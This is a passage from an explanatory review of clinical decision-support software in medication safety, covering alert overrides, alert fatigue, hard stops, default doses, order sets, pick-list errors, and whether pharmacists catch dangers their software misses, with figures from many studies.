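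Clinicians can have a high share of appropriate overrides and still judge alerts poorly. Suppose the prescriber in the example dismisses 80% of alerts at random, without reading them. That makes 864 overrides, of which 792 (92%) are appropriate because the alerts were false. But 72 of the 90 dangerous orders that the software flagged go through. To find out whether clinicians can tell true alerts from false ones, researchers also have to examine the alerts that clinicians accepted.

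Overriding a correct alert can seriously harm a patient, as it did in the case of a 39-fold antibiotic overdose, but few researchers have measured how often overrides lead to harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017 in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and judged 82% of them appropriate. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of these led to a definite or possible injury. The injury rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

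Inappropriate overrides were clearly riskier, but judging by the two rates, they preceded only about 13 of the 56 injuries. The rest followed overrides that the pharmacists considered reasonable. The drug may not have caused some of these injuries, since critical illness can cause the same problems, and reviewers were sure that the drug was responsible in only four cases. The most common event, with 36 cases, was a prolonged QT interval on the electrocardiogram, which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but often passes without symptoms. One patient died after a cardiac arrest. The patient's QT interval was already long when a clinician overrode an alert about combining trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with the antiviral drug ritonavir, and reviewers thought the combination might have caused the arrest.

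The Boston records also show why so many overrides were right. Doctors switching a patient from one anticoagulant to another got a warning about taking both, because the software still counted the old drug as active. Clinicians overrode 99 alerts about a recorded allergy to the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), but 89 of those allergies were to acetaminophen combined with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. The number of alerts had risen about fivefold in 2015, when the hospital switched to a commercial system from software its own staff had refined over the years.

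### Overload or repetition?

The usual explanation for overrides is alert fatigue, but few researchers say how they would recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. They propose identifying fatigue by a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. An override rate cannot show such a fall, because it may have been high from the first day.

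*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort through and so dismiss useful alerts along with useless ones. The remedy would be fewer useless alerts and simpler work. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often. In that case, old alerts would need to be retired or made to look different.

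The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. They received 326,203 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. That rate could hardly fall further, so the results for the reminders are clearer.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. To test whether clinicians became desensitised over time, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later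 in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that the results fit overload and not desensitisation, but their evidence against desensitisation is weak. Six new reminders are very few, and the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become desensitised to alerts in general before the new ones appeared. The study treats repeated alerts as a source of overload, but repetition could also desensitise clinicians. Some of the effect of repeats may not be fatigue. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time, as one would expect if they had already considered the risk and saw no reason to reconsider it.

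Other studies did find that clinicians became less responsive to alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites another in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of drug allergy alerts, and the override rate rose over time.

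Acceptance doesn't always decline over time, however. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, the counts imply, 96% when the patient had not. These clinicians seem to have judged whether the alert mattered for the patient, although having taken a drug before doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

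The Boston figures are also evidence against general alert fatigue. Clinicians in the intensive care units overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Half of the overridden kidney alerts that the pharmacists reviewed concerned electrolytes such as potassium and were clinically unimportant. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when override rates are similar for every type of alert.

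Ancker and colleagues briefly suggest another possible explanation, probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it turns out to matter. This would explain why clinicians accept some alerts for years and dismiss others almost every time. But it is a poor strategy if they don't read the alerts, because a prescriber who acted on a random 8% of the alerts in the example would stop only about seven of the 90 dangerous orders.

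### Interruptions, severity levels and hard stops

Designers can make an alert harder to ignore. In *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective*, Scott, Shah and colleagues (2011) had 24 junior doctors each complete 30 simulated prescribing tasks. In some tasks an alert interrupted the doctor and demanded a response, in others an alert appeared without interrupting, and in the rest there was no alert. Compared with no alert, the odds of a prescribing error were 11.6 times lower with an interrupting alert and 3.2 times lower with a non-interrupting one. But thirty tasks are too few to show whether doctors would keep reading interrupting alerts after seeing thousands of them.

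Many systems therefore reserve interruptions for the more serious dangers. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* describes an English teaching hospital with four levels of warning. The mildest only gives information, the next requires the prescriber to tick a box, the third requires the prescriber's password, and the most serious blocks the order. AHRQ cites a study in which grading alerts by priority helped staff resolve more potential drug injuries, but the evidence is weak. The approach depends on accurate grades, and the major databases often grade the same danger differently.

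An alert that blocks the order is called a hard stop. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial, begun in Philadelphia in August 2006, of a nearly hard stop. The alert was meant to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. Researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to the alert or to the hospital's usual practice, a warning phone call from a pharmacist. Clinicians could override the alert by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

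The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the other group. The response was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the hard stop was still more effective when the trial ended.

Four patients in the hard-stop group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin one day and three days late. The ethics board, which had at first wondered whether it was right to deny the control group such a promising alert, then stopped the trial.

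The hard stops involved only 52 patients, so about one in thirteen had a delay. The delayed patients' records showed no infection or clot the delays could have caused, but nobody counted the bleeds the hard stop prevented, so the trial could not show whether it did more good than harm. The main measure could not settle this either, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed would have counted as a success, even though that is a commission error.

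The problem extends beyond hard stops. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted.

### Filtering out false alerts

If most alerts are false, removing the false ones should help more than making alerts more prominent. Software can filter them out by using more information about the patient. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that used more of the patient's record raised 93% fewer alerts and was better at detecting real problems.

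Machine learning can also be used to predict which alerts clinicians will override, so that those alerts can be hidden. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* cites a program by Lee and colleagues that made this prediction with 91% to 96% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because where clinicians override 90% of alerts, a program that always predicted "override" would be right 90% of the time. A program trained this way also learns to hide true alerts that clinicians wrongly dismiss, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out. That study instead looked for evidence in the patient's record that an allergy alert was false, such as an earlier dose of the same drug that the patient had tolerated.

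Other programs look for orders that seem wrong for the patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that one such product, MedAware, raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the hospital's older system. The alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescribing. The last figure is probably a rate per alert, in which case the total number of changes fell by about nine-tenths. Whether patients lost any benefit depends on how many of the old changes were useful, and the report doesn't give that number. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts. The two kinds of software evidently catch different problems, so a hospital that replaced one with the other could lose some true alerts.

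Muting alerts can hide important ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) examined software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute its alerts. When the researchers modelled this muting, the software's ability to tell which patients would develop sepsis fell almost to chance (0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alert, and muting after that alert hid the later, correct one.

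In the 10,000-order example, suppose a filter removes 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. The number of alerts falls from 1,080 to 180, of which 81 (45%) are true. Before the filter, a prescriber who acted on a fifth of the true alerts stopped 18 dangerous orders. To stop more than that now, the prescriber would need to act on only 23% of the remaining true alerts, which seems easy when nearly half of all alerts are true. But the number of dangerous orders with no alert has risen from 10 to 19, and a prescriber who trusts the alerts more may be even less inclined to check orders without one.

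## How do defaults, pick lists and order sets cause medication errors?

An alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, but defaults, pick lists and order sets shape the order while the doctor is still writing it, without interrupting. When one of these features leads to the wrong drug, dose or time, the order often looks normal and may not trigger an alert.

Koppel, Metlay and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), when most writers saw computer ordering as the solution to prescribing errors. They interviewed and observed staff at a 750-bed US teaching hospital, surveyed 261 junior doctors, and identified 22 types of error that the hospital's ordering system made easier. One patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens to display. In the three months before the survey, 55% of the doctors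 had found it hard to tell which patient they were ordering for, and 23% had this trouble at least a few times a week. Doctors who ordered a drug for "tomorrow" just after midnight delayed it by a day.

Some doctors also mistook the tablet sizes on the screen for dosing advice. The system listed each drug in the size that the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy kept 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered that as the usual dose. Of the doctors, 73% had used the display to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

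The study is now mainly of historical interest because the hospital stopped using the system, which had mostly monochrome screens, in 2004. The survey relied on doctors' memories and did not count wrong orders or injured patients. The abstract implies that three-quarters of the doctors saw each kind of risk weekly or more often, but the survey figures in the paper are lower.

Many similar studies followed. Brown, Mulcaster and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review Of The Types And Causes Of Prescribing Errors*, reviewed 34 of them, published between 2004 and mid-2015, and grouped the causes of error under eight themes:

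- the layout of the screen
- drop-down menus and auto-completion
- confusing wording
- default settings
- inflexible ordering
- repeat prescriptions and other automated steps
- users' working habits, such as entering a whole ward round's orders in one batch
- decision support that gives wrong advice or fails to check what users think it checks

Brown and colleagues chose studies that described errors in detail and left out purely quantitative ones, so their review explains how errors happen but not how often.

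### A default that nobody changed

When default values fill in the order form, the doctor may simply look it over and sign. Brown and colleagues describe a case involving efavirenz, an HIV drug, in which the system set daily doses for 09:00 by default. The patient took one dose at night and got another the next morning. An order for one dose a day looks correct on the form, so to notice the problem, the doctor had to compare the scheduled time with when the patient last took the drug.

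Default doses fail when the patient differs from the one the designers had in mind. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Eslami of gentamicin and tobramycin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. The default dose suited an adult of average size with healthy kidneys. When doctors used it, 86% of orders were overdoses (113 orders), compared with 53% when they did not (66 orders). Doctors evidently found these drugs hard to dose even without the default. If the two groups of patients were alike, the default caused roughly four in ten of the overdoses in orders that used it. But doctors may have departed from the default for patients who were plainly unusual, so the true share could be higher or lower.

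The largest collection of such errors comes from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that receives incident reports from hospitals. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the agency's analysts started with 1,249 reports from 2004 to early 2013, selected the 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed that 324 of those concerned default values in the software.

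| Type of error | Reports |
|---|---|
| Wrong time | 200 |
| Wrong dose | 71 |
| Automatic stop used inappropriately | 28 |
| Other | 25 |

In 314 of the 324 reports, the error did not harm the patient, and another six described unsafe conditions that had not yet caused harm. The other four patients suffered temporary harm. One received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted the default dose. Another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous dose. A third developed a fever after a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic. The fourth patient's sodium level kept rising because the order for an antidiuretic drug carried a default note, "per respiratory therapy", and the nurses wrongly assumed that respiratory therapists were giving it.

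These reports cannot show how often defaults cause errors or harm, because staff report only what they notice, but they do show that a default can end up on the form for different reasons. The analysts could identify where the wrong value came from in 168 reports. In 128 of those, the user had not changed the default. In 19, the software had overwritten what the user entered, and in 16 it had filled in a field the user left blank.

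Users may not easily notice any of these, because a value the software supplied can look exactly like one they typed. The Authority advises hospitals to check whether their software makes the difference easy to see.

### The wrong line in a list

Drugs with similar names appear close together in an alphabetical pick list, so a doctor can click the wrong one. Brown and colleagues report a case in which users confused ethambutol, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, with ethamsylate, a drug that reduces bleeding. If a doctor selects ethamsylate by mistake and the order form fills in a normal dose, nothing on the form looks wrong. An interaction check will probably miss the error too, because it doesn't compare the drug with the diagnosis.

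Prescribers can also select the wrong drug when they search by name. In one case, a prescriber who wanted the HIV drug Viread typed "vir", and accepted the system's suggestion of efavirenz, which has those letters in the middle. Slow systems lead users to click several times and select something they didn't intend, and scrolling the mouse wheel can change the selection after the user has made the right choice.

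The same thing happens with doses, routes and patients. Brown and colleagues mention a case in which picking the wrong dose from a menu led to a prescription for 70 times the intended dose of diamorphine, a strong opioid. At the hospital Koppel and colleagues studied, the system listed patients alphabetically instead of by ward or team, so similar names were next to each other. Some of the later screens also left out the patient's name, which might have helped a doctor notice that they had picked the wrong person.

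Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013), in *The safety of electronic prescribing*, measured how common selection errors were at two Sydney hospitals. Pharmacists reviewed the drug charts for 629 admissions and found 1,164 prescribing errors. They attributed 493 (42%) to the design or use of the ordering system, and 214 of those were wrong selections from a menu. In one, a prescriber editing a ready-made order for a saline infusion chose the epidural route (into the space around the spinal cord) instead of the intravenous route.

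Only 11 of the 493 errors had the potential for serious harm. The most common selection error was a tablet strength that could not make up the intended dose, such as a 5 mg tablet for a dose of 4 mg. Staff caught only 66 of the 493 errors before the study pharmacists did. Because the pharmacists reviewed charts daily, they might have found some errors that staff would have caught later.

The two hospitals used different software. With MedChart, most doctors built an order piece by piece from menus, while Cerner's system steered them towards complete ready-made orders. Wrong selections made up 54% of the system-related errors with MedChart and 22% with Cerner, which suggests that fewer menus mean fewer wrong selections. But the Cerner hospital had more system-related errors overall, with 101 per 100 admissions compared with 71 at the MedChart hospital, although differences between the hospitals'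 patients and staff may explain part of that gap.

### Orders that arrive as a set

With a single signature, a doctor approves every order left ticked in an order set, such as one for pain relief after surgery. Doctors interviewed for a study in the Brown review recalled that a patient with asthma was prescribed a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug that was "hidden" among the other items in a set. Painkillers of this type can trigger asthma attacks in some people.

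A doctor normally has to think of a drug to prescribe it, but a drug already ticked in an order set goes on the chart unless the doctor sees a reason to remove it. The doctor has chosen the set because it suits the operation, and may not check whether each drug suits the patient. For this reason, a doctor quoted in Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* objects to sets that open with every drug already ticked.

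Order sets can also hide the rest of the patient's treatment. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) reviewed 35,322 orders at an Australian children's hospital. Technology contributed to 428 of the 1,315 errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. The most common type of cause was a way of working that paper charts had not required. Within this type, the prescriber had most often not looked at the current drug chart before ordering. This frequently happened with order sets, because the set's screen limited the prescriber's view of the chart. A doctor could therefore order a drug that the child was already taking, and duplicate treatment was the most common result of technology-related errors.

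Experience with the system did not lastingly reduce technology-related errors. Their rate fell from 1.5 per 100 orders just after the system was introduced to 0.9 a year later, but rose to 1.1 after four years, which was not significantly different from the initial rate. Staff turnover may be one reason, since new junior doctors arrive every year. In the fifth year, the researchers re-entered all 428 wrong orders in a test version of the system and judged that its decision support should have prevented only about a third.

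### Using defaults to change prescribing

Some hospitals have used defaults to influence what doctors prescribe, mostly to reduce the number of opioid tablets that patients take home. Trials of these defaults offer better evidence of how strongly defaults affect prescribing than error reports do, because they compare prescribing under different defaults.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) report the largest trial here, with 21,331 patients, in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*. They randomly assigned 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx either to a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions or to their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field. Doctors could change the number freely.

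| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| Other sites | 28.4% | 36.0% |

Prescriptions were shrinking anyway, so about half of the rise in the share of small prescriptions at the sites with the new default would probably have happened without it. After adjustment for differences between the sites and patients, the default raised that share by 7.6 percentage points. Bachhuber and colleagues report an average reduction of 2.1 tablets, but that figure depends heavily on the adjustment. The unadjusted average fell further at the other sites (from 45.1 tablets to 34.7) than at those with the new default (from 32.2 to 25.3).

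Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, found a far larger effect in 237 adolescents and young adults who had their tonsils removed. Reducing the default from 30 doses to 12 changed prescribing by 46 percentage points compared with a control group. This trial was not randomised, which may account for some of the difference. The old default also seems to have influenced the Bronx doctors little. Their median prescription was already 15 tablets, so many must have been choosing their own number. Surgeons who write the same prescription after every tonsillectomy may leave the default alone more often. Chua and colleagues also based the new default on how many doses earlier patients said they had used, so surgeons had less reason to change it.

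Removing a default may also reduce opioid prescribing. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) found that prescribing fell in one emergency department after it removed the default for its most prescribed opioid. They compared the four months before the change with the four months after, without a control group, so part of the fall could be a general decline like the one in the Bronx. Bachhuber and colleagues describe the results of two earlier studies of removal as mixed.

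There is little sign that a smaller default leaves patients in pain on average. In the Bronx, patients at the sites with the new default were not significantly more likely to need another prescription within 30 days. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* cites similar results after surgery. However, Bachhuber and colleagues set the same default for every opioid, which may have been too low for some patients. In an exploratory analysis, the change had a less favourable effect on repeat prescriptions and emergency visits among patients taking the more tightly controlled opioids than among patients taking other opioids.

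An effect of 7.6 percentage points amounts to about 470 of the 6,163 prescriptions that the trial analysed at sites with the new default. A badly chosen default could have misdirected a similar number. Unlike a doctor's miscalculation, which affects one patient's order, a wrong hospital default can repeat the same mistake for every patient whose doctor leaves it unchanged, until someone corrects it. Nine of the Pennsylvania reports concerned defaults that no longer matched current practice.

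### Trust, effort or a slip?

Whether these errors are automation bias depends on why the wrong value stayed on the form. The doctor may have trusted it, found it too much trouble to change, or meant to choose something else.

The junior doctors who mistook stock sizes for usual doses are the clearest example of trust in the system. They relied on the computer's display instead of looking up the dose, which is automation bias even though the software was not offering advice. Trust probably also explains some of the gentamicin and tobramycin overdoses, as well as the painkiller in the order set if the doctor assumed that everything in the set was safe. To test this, researchers could tell half of a group of doctors that specialists had chosen a default dose and the other half that it was merely the pharmacy's pack size. If trust is the cause, the first half should leave the dose unchanged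 more often.

Some errors with defaults happen because changing the order takes effort, not because the prescriber trusts the default. Brown and colleagues describe prescribers who accepted a ready-made order to give a drug twice daily and then typed a comment telling the nurse to give it three times daily. They had plainly read the default and disagreed with it, but the system made the order they wanted hard to enter. The nurse received two conflicting instructions. This is a workaround rather than automation bias. It may be fairly common, since Brown and colleagues cite a study in which the free text conflicted with the rest of the order in 16% of electronic prescriptions. Researchers could test whether effort causes such errors by keeping the default the same and varying the number of clicks needed to change it.

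Changing a value takes a different kind of effort from checking it. A doctor who leaves a default dose to avoid looking up the patient's weight and kidney function shows automation bias, even without much faith in the software's figure, because that figure has replaced the work of finding the right dose.

Ethamsylate for ethambutol, the epidural saline and the 70-fold diamorphine dose were most likely slips, in which the doctor wasn't relying on the computer's judgement. Slips should depend on where items appear in the list, so rearranging the list should change which wrong drugs doctors order. A doctor who slipped should recognise the mistake as soon as someone reads the order back, whereas one who trusted a default dose may defend it. Automation bias can still help a slip to reach the patient. If the doctor signs without rereading the order because no alert has appeared, failing to catch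 the slip is an omission error.

The efavirenz case is harder to classify, because the prescriber may never have looked at the administration time. Researchers could use eye tracking to see whether doctors look at a default before signing, and ask them afterwards what they had ordered. If the software overwrote the right value after the doctor entered it, as in 19 of the Pennsylvania reports, the software alone caused the original error.

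Hospital records seldom show how a medication error happened. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of medication error reports, could assign a cause in only 403 instances (31%). Reviewers can do better with access to the ordering system. In *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024), two pharmacists examined how each order was made, then tried to reproduce the error in a test version of the software. A wrong strength of fentanyl patch, for example, might come from a wrong choice in a menu or from a default that nobody changed. The pharmacists agreed well on such causes (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their categories describe what happened on the screen and don't explain why the doctor didn't correct it.

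The opioid trials also don't show whether doctors keep a default to save effort or because they take it as a hint about the proper amount. Typing a different number takes only a second or two, so effort seems a weak explanation, though it may be enough for a busy doctor with no firm view on whether a patient needs 10 tablets or 15. The prescriptions of doctors who did change the default could help to answer the question. Those doctors should have chosen the same numbers as before if effort were the only reason for keeping the default, but smaller numbers if they took it as a hint.

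A more direct experiment, like Lyell's with drug alerts, would have doctors write the same prescriptions with a blank dose field, a correct default and a wrong one. Varying the wrong default's stated source and how hard it is to change would then show how much of its effect came from doctors' trust in it and how much from the effort of changing it.

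## Do pharmacists notice what their software does not flag?

Pharmacists are supposed to catch the dangerous orders that doctors miss, but the software they use to check them misses some dangers too. Studies provide good evidence on how often such software fails to flag a danger, but very little on what pharmacists do when that happens. Few studies compare how many dangers pharmacists detect with the software and without it. A missing alert alone doesn't prove an omission error, because the pharmacist may recognise the danger anyway.

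### How often the software stays silent

Researchers can test a system by entering orders they know to be dangerous and recording whether an alert appears. Saverno, Hines and colleagues (2011), in *Ability of pharmacy clinical decision-support software to alert users*, report such a test at 64 pharmacies in Arizona. The researchers entered prescriptions for an invented patient whose 18 drugs had 13 clinically important interactions among them. Only 18 of the 64 systems (28%) classified every pair correctly, according to Healthcare IT News' *Pharmacy CDS systems missing potentially dangerous interactions*.

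That standard is strict, because a system failed whether it got one pair wrong or ten. A more useful measure is the share of test pairs raising no alert that were dangerous, which was about a quarter at a typical pharmacy. In practice that share is much lower, because real prescriptions contain far fewer dangerous pairs than the test did.

The same research group found in *Pharmacists' awareness of clinical decision support in pharmacy information systems* (Hines, Saverno and colleagues, 2011) that pharmacists knew little about what their software could check. A pharmacist who wrongly believes that the software compares doses with kidney function will take the absence of an alert to mean that the dose passed that check.

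The Arizona visits took place in 2008 and 2009. Hospitals have a longer record because the Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, includes a software test in its annual survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. A hospital downloads invented patients with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician enters them into the hospital's own system, orders the drugs that the test specifies and records every response. Some of the orders are safe, so that the test can detect systems that raise alerts about everything.

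On average, hospitals' systems flagged 53.9% of the dangerous test orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018, when they missed about one in three. Classen and colleagues suggest that some hospitals leave certain checks to their pharmacists. But they point out that the test orders represent real cases in which patients were injured or killed even though a pharmacist had reviewed the order. Pharmacists therefore do miss such orders, but these cases can't show how often, because the test's designers chose them because they had led to harm.

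Many missing alerts result from hospitals' own settings. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on. They compared its score with those of hospitals that used the same database in 2018.

| Type of danger | Flagged with every alert on | Flagged in hospitals (average) |
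|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |

Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and that company benefits if hospitals' settings are blamed. Hospitals have a reason to switch alerts off, because leaving them all on would produce many more false alerts. Still, scores ranged from 24% to 100%, which shows how much the settings matter.

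The table also shows that the absence of an alert is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. If an order raises no allergy alert, the patient is very unlikely to have a recorded allergy to the drug. The absence of an alert about the patient's diagnosis is much less reassuring, because the average system missed nearly two-thirds of those dangers. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a pharmacist who has learned to trust the software on allergies may trust it on diagnoses too.

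The share of hospitals meeting the Leapfrog Group's standard for computer ordering rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to its *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). But the pass mark is 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, according to the group's *Factsheet* (2026), so a hospital can pass with software that misses four in ten.

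Co and colleagues also cite scores from 2024 for two groups of hospitals. The hospitals within each group used the same record system and drug database, but their scores ranged from 69% to 93% in a group of 17 and from 26% to 89% in a group of 16. A pharmacist who moved between two hospitals in the second group could see familiar screens at both and not know that the software at one missed far more.

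### Alerts that stop working

Hospitals switch some alerts off on purpose, but others stop working without anyone knowing. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid gland. The software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

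In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for code 40. Doctors continued to get reminders for patients who were already taking the drug, whose records kept the old code, but not for patients who started later and had the new one. Because the reminder applied only after a year of treatment, the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, reminders gradually became rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

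Adam Wright discovered the fault by accident in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the system and picked this reminder as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day. By then the reminder had appeared 23,519 times. Wright and colleagues estimate that it should have appeared about 33,300 times, so nearly 30% of the reminders were missing.

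Doctors probably didn't notice the missing reminders because they would have had to work out for themselves that a patient was due for a thyroid test, which the reminder was meant to save them from doing. Many also still got the reminder for other patients, so it seemed to be working.

The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time, and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake. Neither condition specified which answers to accept, so the software treated both as false and no child qualified. About 177,000 reminders failed to appear, though one child could account for several. The reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working. The hospital's log had no record of the edit, so the team had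 to restore old backup tapes to find it.

The other two faults produced false alerts, and users complained almost immediately. After a software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cholesterol tests for a two-month-old boy. Anyone can see that such an alert is wrong, but nothing on the screen shows that an alert is missing.

Hospitals rely heavily on users' reports to find faults in their clinical software. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee this software, and 27 reported at least one malfunction. Twenty-four said that users' reports had revealed such faults, while only six mentioned reviewing data on the software's performance. The survey probably undercounts silent faults because hospitals depend so much on users to report problems, although officers who had experienced a malfunction may also have been more likely to reply. A later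 study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar faults across organisations and record systems.

These reminders were for doctors, but a pharmacist's interaction checks also depend on drug codes and could fail in the same way. The Boston study doesn't show how much the missing reminders affected care, because Wright and colleagues didn't count missed thyroid tests. Some doctors surely ordered the test anyway. The fault created a natural experiment that could have measured the effect, because for more than two years the reminder worked for patients with the old code and failed for those with the new one. If both groups were tested equally often, doctors didn't depend much on the reminder. The comparison would need adjustment because patients with the old code had been taking the drug for longer.

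### Dangerous pairs at the pharmacy counter

The best-known test of pharmacists themselves is a *Chicago Tribune* investigation, *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (Roe, Long and King, 2016). Reporters posed as customers with prescriptions for two drugs that are dangerous together. One pair was clarithromycin, an antibiotic, and simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Together they can break down muscle so severely that the kidneys fail. A doctor working with the newspaper wrote the prescriptions, and reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in the Chicago area, according to ProPublica's *The Breakthrough Uncovering Danger at the Pharmacy Counter*.

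Of these pharmacies, 52% sold both drugs without a warning. Pharmacy Daily and Becker's Hospital Review's *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers* together report failure rates of 30% at Walgreens and 63% at CVS, both large chains, and 72% at independent pharmacies.

The test shows that many pharmacies let a serious drug interaction through, but not why, because the reporters saw what happened at the counter and not what was on the pharmacist's screen. A failure could have been an omission error or an override. A busy pharmacist may also have skipped the check, or known about the interaction but not found time to mention it.

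Missing alerts probably explain less than half of the failures. The reporters brought both prescriptions to the same pharmacy, so its software had both drugs on record. When software misses an interaction, it often has no record of one of the drugs. Hospitals using Medi-Span failed to flag 22% of dangerous interactions in 2018. If the Chicago pharmacies' software was no worse, missing alerts could account for at most 22 percentage points of the 52% failure rate, even if pharmacists noticed none of the pairs the software missed. Some pharmacies may well have had worse software, but the software would have had to miss more than half of these pairs to explain all the failures.

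The pharmacy chains' response doesn't show whether their software failed to flag the dangerous combinations or pharmacists ignored its alerts. *Pharmacists Will Hand Over Drug Combinations That Could Kill You About Half of the Time* (Consumerist, 2016), which blames haste, reports that CVS and Walmart promised more training and changes to their alert software. CVS later upgraded the alert system in its 9,700 stores, according to *Pharmacy chains update safety protocols for drug interactions* (Becker's Hospital Review). That upgrade could have added missing alerts or made existing ones harder to ignore.

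Researchers could find out by using the Arizona and Chicago methods at the same pharmacies. They would first send in customers with prescriptions for dangerous drug pairs, then enter the same prescriptions into each pharmacy's software. This would show how often pharmacists gave a warning when the software raised an alert and when it did not. To show that the lack of an alert misled them, the study would also need pharmacists who checked the same pairs without software.

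### Checking pills with AI

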